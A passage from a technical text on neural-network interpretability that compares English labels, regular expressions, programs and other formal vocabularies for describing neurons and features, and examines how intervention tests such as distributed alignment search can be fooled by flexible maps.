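Researchers could compare primitive sets for neural networks in the same way, by training many networks and recording which functions they learn first or most often. Wu and colleagues came close to this when they used the size of the smallest ρ-set to predict which representations permutation networks learn most often. This comparison can only rank sets that someone has already written down. The order in which a network learns functions also depends on its training data and optimiser, so a fair test would have to vary these while keeping the architecture fixed.

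## Stating a hypothesis in natural language or in a formal language

A language model can write a hypothesis in English as easily as in Python. Most automatic descriptions of neurons and features are short English phrases, which anyone can read. But an English phrase and a piece of code imply different predictions, even when both seem to describe the same thing.

### One feature stated in three ways

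Suppose a neuron is active on the number in "Castro took power in 1959". A researcher could describe it with the sentence "fires on years". Another option is a regular expression, a formal pattern for matching text. This one matches any whole number from 1000 to 2099:

```
\b(1[0-9]|20)[0-9]{2}\b
```

A short program can use the same pattern and also check the previous word:

```
def fires(words, i):
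    year = re.fullmatch("(1[0-9]|20)[0-9]{2}", words[i])
    return bool(year) and i > 0 and words[i-1] in {"in", "since", "by"}
```

The three statements agree on the original example but not on others:

| Text | Sentence | Regular expression | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro took power in 1959 | active | active | active |
| the 1959 revolution | active | active | inactive |
| the bill was 1959 dollars | inactive | active | inactive |
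| she found errors in 1959 files | inactive | active | active |
| the summer of '69 | active | inactive | inactive |
| they waited for years | unclear | inactive | inactive |

The regular expression and the program give a definite answer for every text, so a single counterexample refutes either one. The sentence covers '69 without a special rule, but two readers could disagree about the last row, and its author could accept either result.

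The sentence "fires on years" also implies something its author may not have noticed, which is that the neuron responds differently to 1959 as a year and 1959 as a count. In models such as GPT-2, each position receives information only from earlier text, so the neuron's activation at the number in "she found errors in 1959" must be the same whether "files" or a comma comes next. The sentence therefore can't be exactly true, while the program at least describes something the neuron could do.

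### Labels scored by simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the writing of such labels for GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, OpenAI's GPT-4 read the texts that activated it most, with an activation value beside every token, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then received only the label and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. If aₜ is the real activation on token t and sₜ the simulated one, the label's score is their correlation:

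r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²).

Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones. Doubling all the simulated values would not change the score, so the score does not test whether a label predicts how strong the activations are.

The project labelled all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also notes that a neuron may respond to a concept people have no word for, and that a label leaves out the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. A neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

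Labelling has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### Errors in high-scoring labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023; not the group that developed D-RASP) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on every string the label describes and no others. To look for false predictions, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To look for omissions, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron.

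On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fit its label, and 50% of the strings that activated it fit the label. One neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

Part of the gap arises because the two groups tested different things. A high original score was supposed to mean that a label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the original scores and their own, but all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that can hide a relationship.

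Their explanation of how a wrong label can get a high score is convincing, though. Take the label "the years 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that responds only to 2000. The original scoring used five texts with strong activations and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The label would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, although half of what it predicts is wrong. Testing 2001 directly would reveal the error.

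Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. For example, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps on tasks such as unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities, using groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the relevant concept. These groups changed the answers about as often as random groups did, though neurons labelled as numerical did somewhat better.

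Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had much larger effects, so the labels had missed neurons that mattered. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. This is a problem for any description that covers one neuron at a time, whether it is written in natural language or a formal one.

Some labels were also too vague to test. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues considered a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, but readers would have to learn its rules. The researchers therefore suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better.

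### How researchers score labels now

Researchers still use simulation, but they now also use two simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads a feature's label and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether the label describes them.

How well a label scores depends on how researchers combine the answers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on dogs and cats. If the score is the share of activating inputs that the label covers, "animal" does as well as "pet". If it is the share of the label's predictions that are right, "dog" also gets a perfect score. A score that penalises labels for being either too broad or too narrow avoids this. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses seven measures and 24 test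 cases per evaluation, including borderline and deliberately misleading texts.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores depend on incidental choices. On Pythia-160M, a small model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. They also reworded the labels and calculated how much of the remaining variation reflected stable differences between features. Across two models, that share was 82 to 93% for detection and simulation, but only 24 to 27% for fuzzing. Fuzzing scores therefore depend too much on a label's wording to be a good test of its meaning.

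Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that fuzzing tests can be passed without a label. In the tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, texts that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and texts that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marked tokens, and was given the number in the non-activating texts, was 96.9% accurate. The language models that read the labels were 83.8% accurate.

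The language models did not seem to be counting marks, and Chen does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong. But the result shows that a high score is weak evidence for a label unless it exceeds the score of a rule that counts marks. A comparison with shuffled labels is more informative, and it shows that the labels do contain information about the features. On texts without these cues, simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when the scorer was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label.

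### Rebuilding an activation from a description

A newer way to test a description is to check whether an activation can be rebuilt from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation vector into an English description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). English replaces an SAE's dictionary, so nobody has to label the features afterwards.

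A description can contain false claims and still allow a good reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the test only checks whether the description contains enough to rebuild the activation. A false detail can go undetected if the second model ignores it. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026), further training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour, but also added more unsupported details.

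The descriptions may also repeat what is already in the input. Both models first learn from summaries of the preceding text, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what a reader could get from the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), however, tested Qwen3-8B on attributes such as the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself.

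### Semantic regexes

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a formal language for describing features. It has three primitives. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category. For example, `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". Users can join primitives in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or require a context such as politics. A feature that responds to politicians' surnames after their titles becomes

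```
[:field political title:][:field last name:]
```

The researchers developed the language by examining thousands of features and adding components until they could describe them all. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to describe features of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 both in this language and in two styles of free text.

| Style | Texts shown to the model | Median length | Identical description from new examples |
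|---|---|---|---|
| semantic regex | 10 | 41 characters | 33.6% |
| free text, from a list of tokens and activations | 5 | 55 characters | 12.2% |
| free text, from texts with active tokens marked | 20 | 139 characters | 0.0% |

The semantic regexes were shorter and more consistent, but counting identical descriptions puts free text at a disadvantage. "The word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" count as different even if they were meant to say the same thing. The formal language still makes duplicate features easier to find, because a computer can compare the strings.

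Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as free text. They compared the two using six accuracy measures on three sets of features. In five of the 18 comparisons, their statistical test confirmed that semantic regexes were at most slightly worse. The overall scores were similar, so their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker for some measures than for others.

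In one study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and wrote phrases that should or should not activate them. For nine of the 12 features, they did at least as well with semantic regexes as with free-text descriptions. One free-text description included the detail that "expected to" often indicates anticipation, which led a participant to think, wrongly, that a phrase without anticipation would not activate the feature. The semantic regex contained only the words "expected to". Extra detail helped for another feature, which responded to days of the week but needed a complete sentence around them to become strongly active. Many participants who read the semantic regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, wrote just "Monday".

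The language is only partly formal, because a computer can check a symbol exactly but someone has to decide what belongs to a field. `[:field year:]` would leave most of the uncertainty in "fires on years". Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a feature that responds to names such as Taylor Swift. The description wrongly suggests that the word "guitarist" would also activate the feature.

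### Descriptions of functions with known answers

Nobody has a correct description of a real neuron to check a proposed description against. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using over 2,000 purpose-built functions whose rules are known. Some operate on numbers or strings, while others recognise concepts or recall facts. A language model could run each function on inputs it chose, then had to describe the function. For string functions, it wrote both a description in words and a program.

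The researchers ran each program and checked whether its outputs exactly matched the function's. To score the verbal descriptions, they asked another language model to choose which of three input-output pairs fitted the description. One pair came from the right function and two came from other functions. GPT-4's success rate was 23% for programs and 82% for descriptions.

Guessing would score 33% on the natural-language test, but that explains only part of the gap. The test also accepts less specific answers. For example, a function might change the last letter of a word to the next letter of the alphabet and then reverse the word, so "apple" becomes "flppa". The description "reverses the word and changes a letter" is probably enough to pick out this pair, but a program must specify which letter changes and how. Some programs may also have failed because GPT-4 understood the rule but made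 a coding mistake.

Code makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to decide how much error to accept. One numerical function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 placed the drop between −6 and 0, in both its description and its code. At x = 3, the code returns 0.7, while the real function returns about 9.7. Yet the code's normalised squared error over the whole test range, calculated from the two formulas, is about 0.04, and Schwettmann and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 as a success.

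### New words for a model's concepts

English may also lack a word for what a network represents. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent new words. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers named in 2017. If OpenAI had called it sentiment_M, with M for machine, the name would have reminded readers that the model's concept may differ from the human one. A new word can also replace a long description and combine with ordinary words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

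One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents it. The training examples contain requests such as "Give me a ~short answer", where ~short is the new word, followed by responses that show what it should mean.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small Gemma model. They then asked the model what each word meant and had another model summarise its answers. They tested each summary by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows what percentage of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples was closed by each version of the prompt.

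| Concept | New word | Summary of the model's answers | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers of one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can pass this test without explaining the concept. The summary for "wrong answers" included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong answers, but so are confident false statements, which the summary doesn't cover. This is another behavioural match that may provide little information about the mechanism.

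Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that work as synonyms for models but would make no sense to a person. When asked for a synonym for an early version of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened Gemini's answers. A model's own English label may therefore not mean what a reader thinks.

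One objection is that ordinary English can already describe these concepts. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with plain instructions in another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% against 69.2%. When a prompt used both new words, the figure for the children's style fell to 23.4%, so the words did not combine as well as the argument implies they should.

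These concepts are a poor test of the proposal, because the researchers produced the training examples from English instructions. A harder case in the Gemma study was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability. People can define this concept, but they can't easily recognise it in a text. The word worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples.

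New words coined to describe a model are hard to use in mechanism extraction because they refer to patterns in the model's responses, and nobody has shown that they correspond to particular steps inside it. A new word is also only a name until someone can say when it applies. Calling a feature sentiment_M avoids a false claim about sentiment, but doesn't help predict whether the feature will be active on the next text.

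### Programs that call a language model

A program can leave the vague part of a hypothesis to a language model and state the rest exactly. For the year neuron, it might look like this:

```
def fires(text_so_far):
    return ends_in_four_digits(text_so_far) and \
           ask_model("Is the last number a year?", text_so_far)
```

This program doesn't need a list of words that come before years, and it receives only the text that the neuron could have used. Its author specified four digits, so the program would be refuted if the neuron were active on '69.

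The concept functions in FIND work in a similar way. Each is a Python script that asks Vicuna, an open language model, whether a word is related to a concept such as "works of fiction". The script outputs the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Schwettmann and colleagues checked this primitive separately with words that people had chosen for each concept. The average output was 0.85 for the right concept and 0.08 for words from other concepts. The primitive was much less reliable for some concepts, such as "art", for which words from other concepts averaged 0.46.

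Without that check, a prediction could fail either because the hypothesis is wrong or because the language model misjudged whether a number was a year. A published hypothesis of this kind should also include the exact question and the version of the model.

An English label also becomes a hybrid once a language model simulates it. Together, the label and the simulator produce definite predictions that researchers can refute. This hybrid differs from the year program in how much of the computation the language model performs. In the extreme case, a one-line program could call a language model to predict the neuron's activation. The program might be accurate, but it would leave the whole computation inside an unexplained primitive.

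It therefore makes sense to state formally whatever the formal language can express, and to use words for the rest. Huang and colleagues did this in their tests. The language model that generated their examples made most of its mistakes on labels about spelling, because its input is tokens rather than individual letters, so they checked those labels with regular expressions. A regular expression for "works of fiction" would be impractical, since it would have to list every novel.

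## Testing whether the vocabulary decided the answer

The matrix and coset accounts of permutation networks fitted the same neurons, so a good fit doesn't show whether a description reflects the network or the vocabulary. A researcher can look for better evidence by changing one part of the extraction at a time. The table lists five such checks.

| Check | Expected result if the finding is about the network | Main weakness |
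|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search with primitives removed or added | The formulas may look different but compute the same function | Every library tried may lack the same operation |
| Repeat it on untrained or shuffled networks | The method fails or scores much lower | This exposes an overly flexible method, not a particular wrong answer |
| Test the description outside the fitted range | It still matches the network, including the network's mistakes | The network may work differently there |
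| Examine what the description leaves out | The remaining errors have no pattern, and removing the parts it names destroys the behaviour | Other parts may compensate for the missing ones |
| Change the intermediate values it names | The output changes as predicted | A flexible search for those values can create the effect |

### Changing the primitives

For the first check, the researcher keeps the network and the recorded data fixed and repeats the search with another library. The researcher should compare the functions the formulas compute, including on inputs outside the data, because a change of notation is harmless. In the earlier example of finding the larger of two numbers, adding ReLU to the library changed the preferred formula, but both formulas agree for all numbers. The claim that the network computes a maximum therefore still holds, but the claim about its steps depends on the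 library.

SymTorch's multiplication formula, which includes a sine term, would be a good candidate for this check. If a search without sine returned the plain product with almost the same error, we would learn little about the language model from the sine term. A much larger error would suggest that the model does something unusual on a few inputs. Each library needs several runs because an evolutionary search can return a different formula each time.

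Researchers can also add an operation that the network is unlikely to use. If the search often selects it, it is probably compensating for a poor fit, as may have happened with the IF operator in the force-law experiments.

### Swapping a product or a difference

Two small networks can compute the parity of the bits x and y in different ways:

- Difference network: ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)
- Sum network: ReLU(x + y) − 2 × ReLU(x + y − 1)

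The second neuron of the sum network is 1 only if both bits are 1, so it equals xy on bits. The network therefore computes x + y − 2xy, while the difference network computes |x − y|.

The two networks give the same outputs on bits, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. Like activation patching, it copies a hidden value from a run on one input into a run on another. If the copied value is a product p, the output should become x + y − 2p, where x and y are the second run's inputs. If it is a difference d, the output should become |d|.

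| Current input | Value copied from | Predicted output if it is the product | Predicted output if it is the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the difference network, both neurons are 0 for the input 0, 0 and for the input 1, 1, so copying their values from one input to the other leaves the output at 0. In the sum network, copying the second neuron's value lowers that neuron from 1 to 0 and raises the output to 2. The last row of the table doesn't distinguish the formulas, so the researcher has to choose pairs of inputs on which they disagree.

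The formula x + y − 2xy doesn't match the sum network beyond the inputs it was fitted to. At x = y = 0.5, the network returns 1 and the formula gives 0.5. The product xy equals a value that the network uses when the inputs are bits, but the network doesn't compute that value by multiplying. The intervention shows only that the neuron is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, which would also be true if it computed x AND y or the smaller of x and y.

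### When the network contains neither value cleanly

A larger network could average the outputs of the difference and sum networks. Copying its product neuron's value from a run on 0, 0 into a run on 1, 1 would then raise the output to 1, halfway between the predictions of 0 and 2. A researcher who recorded only whether the output exceeded 0.5 would count this as a success for the product, because the predicted output of 2 also exceeds 0.5. The size of the change would show that the product explains only half of the computation.

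A trained neuron can also be ambiguous because it matches different logic gates at different cutoffs. In one XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, a neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. With a cutoff at −0.003, every input except 1, 1 falls above the cutoff, so the neuron looks like a NAND gate. With a cutoff at 0.321, only 0, 0 does, so it looks like a NOR gate. The neuron holds a rough count of the 1s, but the researcher has to choose a cutoff to describe it in Boolean vocabulary.

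A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the network may not use the value at all, it may combine several mechanisms, or the researcher may have looked for the value in the wrong place.

### How many explanations pass

In the XOR network described earlier, Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 ways to read the neurons of its 85 working subnetworks as logic gates. Another network of the same size had 59 such subnetworks and 114,230 readings. When the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings that passed every intervention grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one reading.

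The researchers call these explanations incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. In the network with 59 subnetworks, only four of the 56 XOR formulas passed the interventions, with 12 mappings in total. All four are ways of writing "at least one bit is 1, but not both". Two use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, and the other two repeat a condition. Most of the disagreement that remains after the interventions is therefore about location.

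### The map is a second vocabulary

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in groups of whole neurons. Larger networks usually spread a value across many neurons, so researchers need a map that turns a layer's activations into candidate variables. Distributed alignment search trains such a map, which converts the activations into new coordinates. The method swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the swaps change the network's output as a proposed algorithm predicts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on new examples that produce the predicted output.

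Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function. Under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and for every possible output, each layer must have some activation that produces it. There must also be countably many inputs and enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly, a complex enough map can compute the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and move the activations to a point that produces the required output.

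The difference network is an exception because its hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which violates the condition about information. An invertible map gives identical activations identical coordinates, so no map of that layer could make the product formula pass.

The theorem shows only that suitable maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. One task was to decide, given two pairs of items, whether both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, an algorithm that first compares the items in each pair fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer, which suggested where the network stores the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested a location. Another algorithm, which copies the first item, scored about 50% with every map. The researchers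 suspect that their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm, so even a poor fit can result from the choice of map.

In the same check on an untrained network with random weights, a nonlinear map reached over 80%. In another task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. Nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for this task perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested. The linear map's score rose during training, roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

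Requiring the maps to be linear would also be a choice of vocabulary. An operator library determines which operations a description can contain, and the class of maps determines which variables. A method that considers only single neurons can't find a value spread over many of them, and one that allows only linear maps can miss values stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and the same problem arises when choosing between a longer formula and a less accurate one.

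### Linear maps can also create a variable

The parity example shows how a linear map can mislead. Add a third neuron to the difference network that holds xy but has no connection to the output. Call the original neurons h₁ and h₂ and the new one a, and define

u = h₁ + h₂ + 2a.

On bits, u equals x + y, and the network's output is h₁ + h₂, which equals u − 2a. Suppose a researcher treats u, a and h₁ − h₂ as the variables, and replaces a with its value from another input while holding the other two fixed. The output becomes x + y − 2a, with the copied value of a, as the product formula predicts for all 16 combinations of current and copied input. But the network never uses a, and removing that neuron changes none of the outputs. The swap works because holding u fixed forces h₁ + h₂ to change whenever a does.

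In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in language models. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. As a deliberately absurd test, they searched Pythia-1B for a variable that makes verbs singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". Using a linear map, they found one that strongly affected the verb.

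They also tested the plausible hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations of the activations had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates succeeded. In those two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving in a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For a feature the researchers considered genuine, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

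Removing the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12% on average. The model hardly needs the two coordinates for addition, but it may still use them slightly, since the drop is more than twice the reported spread of the random trials (0.13 points). Sutter and colleagues note that models sometimes compensate for missing parts, which makes a small drop less conclusive. They add that the model might store the carry elsewhere, in a nonlinear form.

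A successful swap shows that changing a value can control the output, while the removal test checks whether the network depends on that value in normal operation. A D-RASP program can pass the match threshold while disagreeing with its network on 10% of inputs. Those disagreements could be noise, or they could come from a second mechanism that the program leaves out. Sorting them by type of input would help to distinguish the two.

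### Replies to the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the 2025 theorem but deny that it makes the approach useless. They argue that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map gives full control over the algorithm's variables, but that a good explanation also has to predict what the network will do on new inputs. They think few of the maps the theorem allows will help with that.

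They illustrate the difference with two circuits that check whether four bits contain an even number of 1s. One circuit compares the bits in each pair and then compares the two results. The other computes the answer from all four bits in one step. It also compares the first pair but never uses the result. If its variables are suitably redefined, the second circuit counts as an implementation of the first, although setting one of the redefined variables requires rewriting the circuit's rules. Geiger and colleagues accept that this is an implementation but doubt that it explains much.

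Some evidence supports their emphasis on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored poorly. But maps for untrained networks had done well on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so an ordinary held-out test set is not enough. The new inputs have to differ in some way that the proposed algorithm ignores, as names do here.

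Another reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but less so for someone who wants to know which steps the model takes.

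A middle position is to report only what all the explanations that fit the tests share. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), results about what data can identify usually recover a class of equivalent descriptions rather than a single hidden state. For the sum network tested only on bits, that class contains the product, AND and the minimum. The description "a value that is 1 only when both bits are 1" fits all three.

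### Comparing networks without a written interpretation

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without writing down an algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the method generates a sample by altering parts of each original network that don't affect its behaviour on the task. This should produce variants with the same mechanism.

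In each of n rounds, the method makes one comparison for each network. It checks whether the network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear map can turn each into the other. If s is the number of times the answer is yes, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each network always resembles its own variant more, s is 2n and the score is 0. If the networks do so in half of the comparisons, s is n and the score is 1, because the activations provide no evidence that the mechanisms differ.

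This approach distinguished RASP programs that sort from programs that count. Sun and Toneva also applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M counted as equivalent, so a researcher could study the smaller model and apply the findings to the larger one. Some pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

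The parity networks show why activations can be enough for such a comparison. The difference network has the same hidden activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but different ones for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum network does the reverse. No function can turn either network's activations into the other's, so the mechanisms differ, and a researcher can see this without mentioning products or differences.

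The method still depends on choices. Someone has to decide which parts of a network are irrelevant to a task, and the language-model experiment relied on earlier circuit studies for this. Using linear similarity brings back the assumption about maps. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that a definition without one leads to absurd results.

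The score can help check an extraction method whose vocabulary is in doubt, although a high score doesn't identify the shared algorithm. If the method returns different programs for two networks that score close to 1, the difference may come from the language or the search. If it returns the same program for two networks that score close to 0, the program probably leaves out something that distinguishes them.
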